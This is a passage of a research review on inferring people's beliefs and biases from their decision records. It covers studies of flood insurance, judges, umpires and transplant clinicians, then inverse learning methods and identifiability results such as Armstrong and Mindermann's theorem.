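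Reactions to other people's floods are harder to explain this way. In communities that stayed dry but received the same local television stations as a flooded one, purchases rose by about a third as much as in the flooded community. Some reaction to a neighbour's flood is sensible, but it should be stronger when the two places have more in common. The rise was no larger when the flooded counties included the one whose flood history was most similar to the dry community's.

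A more recent study, *Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025), compared insurance purchases after a single storm for homes in the official flood zone and homes just outside it, where the risk was also substantial. Purchases rose sharply in both places, but the increase vanished after three years inside the zone and was highly persistent outside it. Owners outside the zone may have had more to learn, since the official map had not marked their homes as high-risk, and a Bayesian with a weaker prior would change their estimate more. However, buying insurance is entirely voluntary only outside the zone, so the difference may not be due to learning alone.

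Gallagher cites a prevailing view that too few homeowners have flood insurance. If that is right, many of those who buy it during the jump after a flood are sensible to do so, and their mistake is dropping it during the decline that follows.

### Leaning against the last decision

Officials sometimes react to their own previous decision before they know how it turned out. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied this in US asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance events should alternate more than they do, for example, that tails is more likely after a run of heads. A judge with this belief who has just granted asylum will expect the next applicant to have a weaker case.

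Courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and judges hear them in the order of filing, so a strong case shouldn't tend to precede a weak one. Across 150,357 decisions, the average grant rate was 29%, and judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The gap grew to 3.3 points when the researchers left out judges who grant or deny almost everything and looked only at similar cases heard on the same day.

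In an experiment, the loan officers judged old applications in random order, knowing that their decisions would not affect any real loan. In an earlier presentation of the work, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) report that officers whose pay didn't depend on telling good loans from bad were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one. The difference was close to zero among officers with a financial reason to be accurate.

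Each set of six applications contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. After a good loan, three of the remaining five are good (60%), and after a bad one, four of the five are (80%). An officer who knew this would be right to be less likely to approve a loan just after approving one. But nobody told the officers, and if they had worked it out, the effect should have been strongest among those who earned more for accuracy, whereas it was weakest among them.

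Baseball umpires provide the clearest comparison with the Bayesian benchmark. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike or a ball, and tracking equipment records exactly where it went. For pitches in the same location, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The gap was about 3.5 points for pitches near the edge of the strike zone and 0.2 points for obvious ones. After a called strike, the next pitch was slightly more likely to be in the strike zone, so a Bayesian umpire who was unsure about a pitch and took the previous call into account would lean towards calling another strike. The umpires' reaction therefore had the wrong sign, which we can tell without choosing a prior.

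Chen and colleagues can't fully separate the gambler's fallacy from a contrast effect, in which an average case looks poor after a strong one. But they find that the order of recent decisions matters, not just the number of approvals, which is evidence that officials aren't trying to meet a quota.

These officials were not learning from outcomes, so a model of how beliefs change would describe them wrongly. In the earlier habit model, the effect of habit would be negative for them, meaning that having just chosen an action makes them less likely to choose it again.

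Consecutive decisions can also be positively correlated. Jin, Tang and colleagues, in *Path dependency in physician decisions*, found that emergency physicians tend to treat a patient the way they treated the one before, especially when the two patients are similar or the physician is less experienced. Similarity and inexperience also strengthened the asylum judges' tendency to alternate, so these conditions seem to increase the previous case's influence without determining its direction. An analyst has to estimate the direction separately in each setting.

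### How long the reactions last

| Recent case | Reaction | Strongest | No longer detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cancer diagnosis | More tests | Within the hour | After about an hour |
| Complicated delivery | Switch of delivery method | Next delivery, within 20 hours | One delivery later, or after 72 hours |
| Pulmonary embolism | More tests for embolism | First 10 days | After 10 days, but with wide margins of error |
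| Bleed on warfarin | Less warfarin | Months 4 to 9 | Still present at the end of a year |
| Flood | More flood insurance | The year after | After nine years |

Flood insurance comes closest to the jump and steady decay that the adjustment rule predicts. If each year counts as one outcome, a learning rate of about 0.2 would produce a decline of roughly the right speed. The deliveries would require a learning rate close to 1. Nothing suggests that homeowners and obstetricians learn that differently, and the time course is unclear even within obstetrics. Patient Safety Solutions describes a slower cycle in hospitals that encouraged vaginal births after an earlier caesarean. The rate of these births would climb, then plummet after an obstetrician encountered or heard of a ruptured uterus. This is an impression unsupported by figures, but it suggests a longer memory than Singh found.

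The warfarin results don't fit a decay, since the reaction was larger after three months than at the start. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that some physicians may not have known about the bleed when they treated their next patients, which would make the early reaction look too small. The margins of error for the first two periods also overlap, so the increase could be partly chance. The wavy recency effect includes a similar delayed caution, but it also includes unusual boldness soon after a loss, which the physicians didn't show.

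The delivery data are better for testing whether there is a wave, because Singh could examine the effect of each earlier case separately. In the laboratory, people took the most risk three rounds after a rare loss. The obstetricians moved away from a method right after it led to a complication, but a complication two to four deliveries earlier had no detectable effect. This matches the brief caution that Barron and Yechiam saw immediately after a loss, but not the later peak in risk-taking.

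These studies show much less about the other half of the laboratory pattern, which is neglect of a risk during long quiet periods. Each one compares behaviour after an event with behaviour just before it, when people may already have been neglecting the risk. When their behaviour returns to its old level, they may be returning to an accurate estimate or to neglect. Telling these apart requires a measure of the risk that doesn't come from their own decisions.

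## Recovering changing beliefs from records of decisions

The studies of warfarin, deliveries and floods each measured the reaction to one kind of event. Two more ambitious methods, presented at conferences in 2022, are designed to reconstruct a decision-maker's beliefs case by case over a whole record and to show how experience changed them. Their developers applied both to liver transplants in the United States. *Inverse contextual bandits* uses only contexts and actions, while *inverse online learning* also uses outcomes. Both followed research with the narrower aim of working out what a learner wants.

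### Inferring a learner's goal

In 2019, Jacq and colleagues posed the problem of "learning from a learner". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes the problem as watching someone whose policy keeps changing and looking for the goal that explains each change.

A learner's choices can reveal more about their preferences than an expert's. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which one action yields an apple and another a banana, but the results are sometimes swapped. If they are swapped half the time, both actions give the same mix of fruit, so an expert has no reason to prefer either action, and we can't infer their tastes from their choices. A learner who hasn't worked this out will repeat an action that has just produced an apple if they prefer apples, and switch if they prefer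 bananas.

An observer who ignores the learning loses this advantage. Giles and Chan simulated agents that learned to move around a small grid with 25 possible goals, so a blind guess had a 4% chance of being right. After watching 181 attempts, an observer who wrongly assumed a fixed policy gave the true goal a probability barely above 4%. Assuming that the agent learned, but getting the details of the update rule wrong, usually did less damage. For one type of learner, the observer still gave the true goal a probability of at least 20% under most of the incorrect settings tried.

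These results support modelling how someone learns, even if the model is only roughly right. But the observer recovers one fixed goal, such as a preference for apples. To find a bias, an analyst needs to know what the learner believed while learning, including any false beliefs.

### Filling in the missing feedback

Hüyük and colleagues treat each liver allocation as a choice among the waiting patients. In machine learning, a *bandit* problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, where the learner sees only the payoff of the option they chose. It is *contextual* if the learner also knows something about each option in advance. In this case, each patient's context is eight features: age, blood-group mismatch, weight difference from the donor, dialysis, life support and three blood tests.

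The value of giving the liver to a particular patient is a weighted sum of that patient's features:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

The decision-maker doesn't know the true weights. After each transplant they receive feedback r, which equals the value of the match plus random noise with variance σ². The record doesn't contain r.

Their belief about the weights is a normal distribution, with a mean μ for the best guess and a covariance matrix Σ for the uncertainty. In the main version of the method, they update it exactly as Bayes' rule requires:

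Σ_new⁻¹ = Σ_old⁻¹ + xxᵀ/σ²

μ_new = Σ_new (Σ_old⁻¹ μ_old + r x/σ²)

If there is a single feature that equals 1 and the belief has variance v, this is the adjustment rule with a learning rate of v/(v + σ²). The learning rate shrinks as cases accumulate.

To choose a patient, the decision-maker draws one set of weights at random from their belief and applies the softmax rule to the values those weights give. Someone who is unsure of the weights will therefore choose less consistently than someone who is sure. The random draw allows for some experimentation, which inverse online learning rules out.

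The analyst has to recover beliefs that depend on feedback nobody wrote down. However, anyone who knew the starting belief and all the feedback could calculate every later belief. The method therefore alternates between guessing the feedback and improving the rest of the model:

1. Start with a guess at the true weights and the decision-maker's starting belief.
2. Draw many possible histories that fit the recorded choices. Each history contains the feedback after every transplant and the weights the decision-maker had in mind at every choice.
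3. Adjust the true weights and the starting belief to make those histories more probable.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat.

If a team begins to pass over patients on dialysis, the histories in step 2 will tend to contain disappointing feedback from earlier dialysis patients, since that would explain the change.

The method assumes that people update their beliefs correctly, which seriously limits its use for detecting faulty updating. It attributes an overreaction to more extreme feedback. In the one-feature case, suppose a decision-maker's best guess moves from 0.2 to 0.4. A Bayesian with a learning rate of 1/2 would need feedback of 0.6 to make that change, while someone who overreacts, with a learning rate of 1, would need only 0.4. The analyst can't see the feedback, so the person who overreacted looks like someone who updated correctly after a very good result.

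Hüyük and colleagues also offer a variant with no update rule. It assumes only that beliefs change smoothly, with each belief equal to the previous one plus a random step that is usually small. This makes the variant more flexible, but it recovers only the path of beliefs. It can show that a team came to care more about kidney function, but not which experiences caused the change or whether they justified it.

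### Tests on simulated learners

Nobody knows what real clinicians believed, so Hüyük and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated decision-makers. They took patient and organ features from real records and set the true weights by relating those features to survival after transplant. One decision-maker knew the true weights from the start. Three learned by Bayes' rule but chose in different ways. The beliefs of the other three moved towards the true weights along preset paths.

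The error in the table is the sum of the gaps between the estimated and actual weights, averaged over time. "Equal weights" is the error from giving every feature the same weight without looking at any decisions.

| Simulated decision-maker | Equal weights | Assuming a fixed policy | Assuming Bayesian updating | Assuming smooth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights throughout | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
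| Bayesian, draws weights from the belief | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Bayesian, favours uncertain options | 0.391 | 0.241 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| Bayesian, uses the best guess | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
| Learns everything at once halfway through | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Improves steadily | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Improves, then relapses | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

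The errors range from 0.120 to 0.234 for the Bayesian version, from 0.134 to 0.201 for the smooth version and from 0.154 to 0.262 for the fixed-policy method. In every row, one of the two new versions has the lowest error.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Each figure averages only five runs, and in the first four rows the fixed-policy method has standard errors between 0.09 and 0.24. The first row is odd because that decision-maker did have a fixed policy, so a method that assumes one should do well, yet the fixed-policy method's error is twice that of the Bayesian version. Its fitting procedure probably went wrong in some runs. In a second set of tests, where all the methods used a slightly wrong formula for the value of a match, the fixed-policy method had the lowest error for this decision-maker, at 0.125. The last two rows are more dependable, and the improvement there is small.

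The Bayesian version also fails when its assumption is badly wrong. For the decision-maker who learned everything at once, it was hardly better than giving all eight features equal weight (0.234 against 0.238). The smooth version did much better. In a separate test, where a new allocation policy was introduced abruptly and later withdrawn, the smooth version's error was 0.308, against 1.158 for the fixed-policy method. A method designed to detect sudden changes did about as well as the smooth version, at 0.310.

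An alternative, cutting the record into five periods and fitting a fixed policy to each, gave errors between 0.289 and 0.369, worse than fitting one policy to the whole record. Each period contains only a fifth of the decisions, and its policy is fitted without data from neighbouring periods.

When analysing the simulated records, Hüyük and colleagues set the steepness of the choice rule and the noise in the feedback to the values they had used to create the learners. Both values are unknown for real clinicians, and assuming the wrong steepness can make a slow learner look like a fast one.

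The simulations also show that a method can predict choices well without recovering beliefs well. For the Bayesian who draws weights from the belief, the fixed-policy method predicted choice probabilities almost as accurately as the Bayesian version did (an error of 0.025 against 0.024 on a standard measure), but its error about the beliefs was nearly 50% larger.

### Using the recorded outcomes

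Chan and colleagues have recorded outcomes for the accept-or-decline decisions they study, so they don't need to invent feedback. This makes it possible in principle to estimate how clinicians react to what happened. Three linked components produce each decision:

- **Memory.** A neural network takes the previous memory and the latest context, action and outcome. It returns the mean and spread of a normal distribution from which the new memory comes.
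- **Perceived effect.** A second network turns the memory into one weight for each feature of an offer. The perceived effect of accepting is the weighted sum of those features.
- **Choice.** The S-shaped curve converts the perceived effect into a probability of accepting. The model estimates the curve's steepness and threshold along with everything else.

The decision depends only on the difference between the outcomes the clinician expects from accepting and declining, so Chan and colleagues fix the weights for declining at zero. The method can therefore estimate how much better a clinician thinks accepting would be, but not how long the clinician expects the patient to live in either case.

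Fitting the model is difficult because the memory is hidden. Chan and colleagues train another network to guess the memory at each point from the record. It uses later decisions as well as earlier ones, since a clinician who turns down every older donor in April may already have lost faith in them in March. The training objective is to maximise

(log-probability of the recorded actions, given the guessed memories) − (distance between the guessed memories and those the update rule predicts)

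The second term penalizes any guessed memory that doesn't follow reasonably well from the previous one and the case between them. Without this penalty, the memories could just encode what the clinician was about to do. Statisticians call an objective of this form an *evidence lower bound*.

The method relies on three assumptions. Under *mutual observability*, the record contains everything the clinician knew at the time and nothing else. Under *perceived optimality*, the clinician is more likely to accept when the perceived effect is larger. Under *continual adaptation*, the policy may change after any case but need not, so a fixed policy also satisfies this assumption.

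The other two are harder to defend. Jenkins and colleagues interviewed British transplant clinicians, who talked about out-of-hours working. If a team declines more livers at night and the record doesn't show which offers came at night, the model will attribute the refusals to whatever else differs about those offers. A doctor could also decline a liver out of exhaustion, though Chan and colleagues argue that a doctor who violated perceived optimality would have to be malicious.

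Another problem is that the model adds a patient's survival time to the memory before the next offer, although the clinician may not learn it for years. Chan and colleagues reply that the strongest signal is usually a death soon after the decision. That is reasonable for early deaths, but the model's clinician also learns of long survivals far too early.

They test the method by predicting decisions held back from training. They measure performance with the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen accepted offer a higher probability of acceptance than a randomly chosen declined one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

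| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Inverse online learning | 0.824 |
| Fixed policy, deep neural network | 0.803 |
| Fixed policy, weighted sum of features | 0.798 |
| Clinicians assumed to know the true effects | 0.553 |

Inverse online learning ranks about two more pairs in every hundred correctly than the deep fixed policy does. The gain is still notable, because at any one moment inverse online learning uses only a weighted sum of features. Letting the weights change with the record helped more than using a complicated fixed policy.

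That doesn't establish that the clinicians were learning from outcomes. A centre's recent decisions also reflect how selective it is and changes in national rules. One could separate these explanations by fitting the same model without the outcomes and checking whether its predictions got worse.

The last row of the table shows that assuming clinicians know the true effects gives poor predictions of their decisions. The analyst must estimate those effects from the same record, in which doctors chose who received which liver, and Chan and colleagues blame the poor score on unrealistic assumptions about cause and effect in that step. The score therefore does not prove that clinicians hold false beliefs.

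### Larger shifts after bad outcomes

The finding closest to an update rule is that, after a centre declined an offer, its policy moved further towards accepting the next one if the patient then did badly than if the patient did well. In the main text, Chan and colleagues do not compare these shifts with a Bayesian benchmark, so the larger shift is not necessarily an overreaction to bad news.

A Bayesian would often show the same pattern. Suppose a clinician believes that 5% of patients die soon after the centre declines a liver for them, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from seeing one death in 20 cases. A death raises the estimate to 2 in 21, or 9.5%, while a survival lowers it to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The shift after the death is 19 times as large as the shift after the survival, but both are correct, because a rare outcome carries more information than a common one. Evidence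 of a bias would have to come from the ratio of the two shifts, or from how quickly each one faded.

The results also describe whole transplant centres, because the data did not identify individual clinicians. A centre's policy can change when a cautious surgeon retires and a bolder one arrives, even if neither changes their mind. Migration causes the same difficulty in the flood insurance study. Chan and colleagues say their method would work equally well on individual clinicians if the records identified them.

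### Two histories of one severity score

In 2002, the United States began using the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) to rate how sick patients on the liver transplant waiting list were. The score combines three blood measurements: creatinine, which reflects kidney function; INR, which measures how slowly blood clots; and bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver removes. Both methods trace how much weight these measurements carried over time, but their results differ.

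Hüyük and colleagues applied the smooth-change variant to a sample of 2,500 transplants, comparing each recipient with two other patients who were waiting at the time. In 2000, creatinine and INR were the least important of the eight features. They gained importance after 2002, lost some of it late in the decade and gained again from 2015. Bilirubin did not gain importance until 2008.

In the acceptance decisions that Chan and colleagues studied, the MELD score was the main consideration when it was new, but its weight then fell and the policy stabilized. They suggest that clinicians became reluctant to rely on a single score, and that some turned down livers even for very sick patients in the hope of a better match. They cite a 2012 study in which 84% of the patients who died while waiting had a score of at least 15 and had declined at least one offer.

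The two accounts can both be right, because they concern different decisions. If a national rule offered every liver to the sickest patient first, and centres accepted or declined based only on the donor's age, most livers would go to very sick patients. Severity would then look important in the matching data but have no weight in the acceptance data.

The rise in the matching data may therefore be weak evidence of learning. A rule that ranks patients by MELD will make the score's components more important even if no clinician's beliefs change. The later fall could have a similar cause. Hüyük and colleagues attribute it to the growing use of exception points, which give priority to patients with conditions such as liver cancer that the blood tests don't capture. If so, the allocation system may have followed the official priority order throughout, while the link between that order and the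 blood tests weakened. The renewed rise from 2015 coincides with a cap on those points.

The two studies also measured importance differently. In the matching study, a feature's importance is its share of the total weight, so it can fall just because another feature's weight has risen. Before 2002, allocation depended mainly on how long a patient had waited, which is not among the eight features, so the estimates for 2000 leave out the policy's main factor.

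Hüyük and colleagues point out that their method found these changes without any information about the policy events. This is a fair test for the rise after 2002, which anyone would have predicted, but a weaker one for the other changes. Bilirubin carries less weight in the MELD formula than the other two tests, and the researchers suggest that its importance may have become apparent only later, when patients were generally sicker. A different delay could have prompted a different explanation. They themselves warn that it is not valid to run the method first and then look for events that explain the trends it finds.

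Both histories show that priorities changed, but not that anyone made a mistake. Judging whether a weight was too high or too low at a given date requires a benchmark, and neither study provides one for the real data.

### Small neural networks

Laboratory experiments produce much cleaner records, because one individual makes hundreds of similar choices and each outcome follows immediately. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Li, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses such records to learn update rules without specifying them in advance. Its networks resemble the memory component of inverse online learning but are far smaller. Many have only one to four units, each carrying a single number from one choice to the next.

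They compared these networks with more than 30 conventional models of animal learning, including versions of the adjustment rule and Bayesian updating. The networks predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better in every data set, although some improvements were small. For most of the animals' behaviour, the networks needed only one or two numbers to summarise the past.

With so few numbers, a researcher can plot how each outcome changes the learner's preference and infer the rule from the plot. In one task, monkeys chose between two options that were rewarded 70% and 30% of the time, and the two rates swapped without warning. A Bayesian who understands this setup treats a failure of one option as evidence in favour of the other. But after a failure, the monkey whose data Li and colleagues plotted moved towards indifference, which is closer to what the adjustment rule predicts. Its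 learning rate also varied with how strongly it already favoured one option.

A network with two units revealed that when an option failed, the monkey's estimate of its value drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. Conventional models did not include this drift. When Li and colleagues added it to a simple adjustment model, that model predicted almost as well as the network. A flexible model can therefore suggest hypotheses to test with a simpler one.

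They also checked whether the networks would produce complicated rules where none existed, by simulating learners that followed known adjustment or Bayesian rules. The networks predicted these learners about as well as the true rule did, and they needed as many units as the rule had quantities to keep updating.

The main obstacle to using this approach outside the laboratory is the amount of data it needs. The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 choices per individual to beat the conventional models. Li and colleagues reduced this number by training a large network on many individuals, then training a small network to reproduce its predictions for one of them. In one of the mouse tasks, 350 choices were then enough. The method also beat conventional models with human participants, who made 150 to 200 choices each. However, it used data from around 900 to 2,000 people per task and worked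 best with 5 to 20 units.

Emergency physicians in the study of embolism testing saw an average of two breathless patients a month. At that rate, a physician would take almost 15 years to make 350 testing decisions. The networks also track which option an individual prefers, not what outcomes they expect. A preference can come from habit or from a belief, so a researcher who wants to find a false belief still needs something like the perceived effect in inverse online learning.

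*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which networks first learn to imitate a Bayesian model and then train further on people's actual behaviour. In a task where people had to discover the rule behind a set of categories, these hybrids predicted learning better than networks given only one kind of training. They also captured people's tendency, by the end of the first block of trials, to favour single-feature rules more than the Bayesian model prescribed. This design is attractive for finding biases because the difference between the network before and after the second stage of training measures how people depart from a benchmark.

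### Later methods for inferring goals and beliefs

Some of the work since 2022 has gone back to inferring goals. In *IBCB*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) consider learners who update in batches, as a transplant team might if it reviewed its results once a quarter. Inverse contextual bandits assumes an update after every case, so it doesn't fit such learners. It is also slow, because it has to sample many possible histories. Xu and colleagues avoid the sampling by replacing the unseen feedback with the average feedback that the true weights would produce. Each recorded choice then becomes an inequality requiring that the chosen option looked at least as good as the others. The method finds the smallest weights that satisfy all the inequalities.

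This is much faster, but using average feedback removes luck from the model. The model can't represent a learner who was misled by an unusual run of cases, or one who updates badly.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) infers a learner's goal from how much the learner's policy changes. The method groups successive attempts into bundles, estimates one policy for each bundle and works out what rewards would have moved the learner from one policy to the next. Larger bundles give more data for each estimate but blur the changes the analyst wants to measure. The method worked on simple simulated navigation problems, but it requires the analyst to know the learning rate. Under the paper's update rule, a learner who adjusts twice as fast as the analyst thinks will appear to care twice as much about the rewards. In studies of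 human bias, the learning rate is usually one of the unknowns the analyst is trying to estimate.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* returns to beliefs. It considers learners who choose each option with a probability that depends on its estimated value μ, their uncertainty σ about that value and a threshold κ common to all options:

P(option) = v((μ − κ)/σ)

Here v is a known S-shaped curve. Anyone who knows the probability and σ can run the formula backwards:

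μ = κ + σ × v⁻¹(P(option))

When the analyst subtracts one option's value from another's, the unknown threshold cancels, leaving the gap the learner perceives between them. The analyst doesn't need to know any outcomes, because the uncertainty σ depends only on how often the learner has tried each option. This assumes that the learner counts evidence as a Bayesian would and that the analyst knows the learner's prior and the noise. If the learner is overconfident, with half the uncertainty the analyst assumes, the analyst will infer gaps twice as large as those the learner perceives.

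The analyst also has to estimate the probabilities from choices, and an error in those estimates matters more when the learner strongly favours one option. Take two options with equal uncertainty σ, and let v be the cumulative normal curve. If the learner picks the less favoured option 30% of the time and the analyst estimates 31%, the inferred gap is wrong by about 0.06σ. If the true figure is 0.1% and the analyst estimates 1.1%, the gap is wrong by 1.6σ, although both estimates are off by one percentage point. The method therefore uses only the rounds in which the learner was still reasonably likely to pick either option.

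An observer who tries to recover the true values instead of the learner's beliefs faces a related limit. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* cites a 2022 proof by Guo and colleagues that the observer's error in estimating an option's value cannot shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tries it. Good learners soon mostly stop trying poor options. For a typical good learner, squaring the length of the record, from 100 choices to 10,000, lowers the minimum error for a poor option by only about 30%.

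A clinician who has almost stopped accepting livers from older donors might think they are slightly worse than other livers or that they are disastrous, and the record of refusals would look nearly the same in either case. Because of the hot stove effect, such a clinician is also unusually likely to hold a false belief about these livers.

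## When behaviour cannot reveal a bias

Observing more of a clinician's decisions would eventually show how strongly they distrust livers from older donors. In other cases, more observations wouldn't help, because two different explanations predict the same decisions no matter how many are recorded.

Suppose that accepting a certain kind of liver raises a patient's chance of being alive a year later by 10 percentage points, compared with waiting. Most clinicians at a centre know this and accept 88% of these livers, which is what the S-shaped acceptance curve gives for a steepness of 20 and a threshold of zero. One clinician accepts only 70%. At least four explanations fit:

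| Explanation | What is different about this clinician |
|---|---|
| False belief | Thinks the gain is 4.2 points |
| Different goal | Knows the gain is 10 points, but is undecided at a gain of 5.8 points instead of zero |
| Private information | Sees damage in 30% of these livers that the record omits, and declines those |
| Noise | Knows the gain and has the usual goal, but chooses less consistently (a steepness of 8.5) |

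A clinician needs better data only if they hold the false belief. If private information explains the clinician's behaviour, the clinician may be right and their colleagues wrong.

Acceptance rates for other kinds of liver can reveal the noise. Where the true gain is 20 points, the noisy clinician accepts 85%. A clinician who underestimates every gain by 5.8 points accepts 94%, and so does one who demands an extra 5.8 points. These last two have the same acceptance rate for every kind of liver, because the rate depends only on the perceived gain minus the threshold.

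### Goals and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person's goal as a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation. A *planner* p turns the goal into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner covers everything that happens between having the goal and acting, including the effects of false beliefs and biases. They assume that an observer already knows the policy perfectly and has to work out both p and R from it, so watching the person for longer can't help.

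For any policy π and any goal, some planner produces π when given that goal. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces π whatever the goal is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

One might hope to get around this by preferring the simplest explanation. But some very simple explanations are absurd. Applied to a clinician, they include:

- The clinician has no goals and just happens to act this way.
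- The clinician's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they always succeed.
- The clinician's only goal is to avoid doing what they do, and they always fail.
- The clinician wants patients to die, but plans as if wanting the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. The first three explanations contain little else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The last is a sensible explanation with both the goal and the planner reversed, which adds almost nothing to its length.

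A sensible explanation is probably longer than the first three, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For instance, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and the results assume a language in which operations like reversing a sign take little code.

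Nobody seriously believes that the clinician wants patients to die, and people often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from behaviour alone. The two researchers consider their result "no reason for despair", and hope that a few such assumptions and enough data could be used to infer the rest.

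Most methods for recovering beliefs already work this way. An analyst who assumes a threshold of zero and a steepness of 20 can infer a perceived gain of 4.2 points from the clinician's 70% acceptance rate. But if the clinician knows the true gain and wants a margin of 5.8 points, the analyst has attributed a false belief to a clinician who doesn't hold it.

### Inferring what someone overlooks

If the analyst allows only a few plausible goals, a wrong explanation can fail to fit. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, demonstrate this with simulated drivers who overlook things. Each driver plans a route using a simplified picture that contains only some of the objects on the road. The probability of using a given picture is proportional to

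exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in the picture + bias towards those objects)

The bias is negative for objects that the driver tends to ignore. For every possible picture, the method calculates how likely a driver using that picture would be to take the observed route. It then estimates the biases by finding the values that make all the observed routes most likely.

In a small grid world, drivers earn 100 points for reaching a goal. They lose 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice makes them slip sideways 40% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice, then tried to explain them with a driver who noticed everything but got extra reward for crossing ice between cones. This explanation did poorly, even when they also fitted noise and impatience. The original driver crossed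 two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed the first patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some goal would reproduce the original routes, but it would have to be more contrived than a liking for ice.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50, and gave the method 125 trips from each. It recovered the drivers' biases about cones and ice well, but their biases about parked cars less accurately.

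This follows from the formula. Suppose a driver would lose 10 points by overlooking a cone, 100 by overlooking a parked car, and 1 by including either in the picture. A driver with a bias of −20 against both will ignore the cone, since 10 − 1 − 20 is negative, but include the car, since 100 − 1 − 20 is positive. Drivers with biases of −50 and +50 about the car will also both include it, so they take the same routes and we can't tell from those routes which bias they have. A tendency to overlook something is therefore harder to detect when overlooking it would lose the driver more points.

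This assumes that people notice things because they matter, and drivers who hit parked cars seem to be counterexamples. Such a bias may also be harmless in the situations on record but harmful in a less familiar one, where the driver doesn't realise what is at stake.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested the method in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They simulated 215 drivers, each of whom paid attention to only one other vehicle per trip. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover a driver's biases, which concerned the direction and movement of other vehicles. Real drivers would probably need more data, because the simulated ones followed exactly the model that the method assumes, had known goals and never changed their mental picture of the road during a trip.

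### A biased person and an unbiased one in a different world

An observer can know someone's goal and still be unable to detect a bias. Biechy and colleagues, who also proved that a learner can fall into the confirmation trap, proved this for a simpler bias that doesn't change with the person's confidence.

Each option either succeeds or fails. The person registers a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. If an option's true success rate is μ, the person perceives a success rate of

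ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Take someone who registers 80% of successes and mistakes 10% of failures for successes. They choose between two options with true success rates of 0.9 and 0.5. The rates they perceive are

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45

Now take an unbiased person whose options actually succeed 73% and 45% of the time. Both people start with the same beliefs and choose by Thompson sampling, so they have the same probability of picking each option in the first round. If they pick the same option, they are equally likely to register a success, and so equally likely to form the same new beliefs. The same reasoning applies to each later round, so every possible sequence of choices has the same probability for both people.

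An observer who sees only choices therefore can't do better than guessing. Any test that wrongly flags 10% of unbiased people will miss 90% of biased ones. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, machine learning classifiers and the best possible decision rule were each correct about 50% of the time. The argument applies to Thompson sampling and to any other shared way of learning and choosing that depends only on the outcomes the person has registered.

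The bias in this example is fairly mild: it shrinks the perceived gap between the options from 40 points to 28, so the person will be slower to settle on the better one. But someone who registers 30% of successes and mistakes 80% of failures for successes would perceive a success rate of 35% for the better option and 55% for the worse one, and would come to prefer the worse one. An observer who didn't know the true rates would see a person learning which option is better.

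The theorem applies only when u and v are fixed. Under confirmation bias, people discount failures more as they grow more confident. It is an open question whether choices alone can reveal this.

### Forcing an option to fail

Biechy and colleagues propose a test for observers who can interfere. The observer makes an option fail several times in a row, regardless of what would have happened naturally, and watches whether the person gives up on it.

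Suppose the person's belief about the option is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so they expect it to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased person expects a success rate of 5/22, or 23%, and has probably switched to another option. A person whose confirmation bias counts every failure as a success expects 21/22, or 95%, and stays.

In simulations with this starting belief, the test classified 95% of people correctly after 16 rounds when the observer also dictated which option they took. A gentler version, which forced failures only when the person chose the option freely, took 27 rounds to reach the same accuracy, but unbiased people experienced about 10 forced failures instead of 16. Both versions needed far fewer rounds than the 260 that the theorem guarantees are enough.

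However, these simulated people had an extreme bias, with a chance below 0.03% of registering the first forced failure. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias, raising this chance to about 11%, the gentler test did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds, while the version with dictated choices still reached it after 24.

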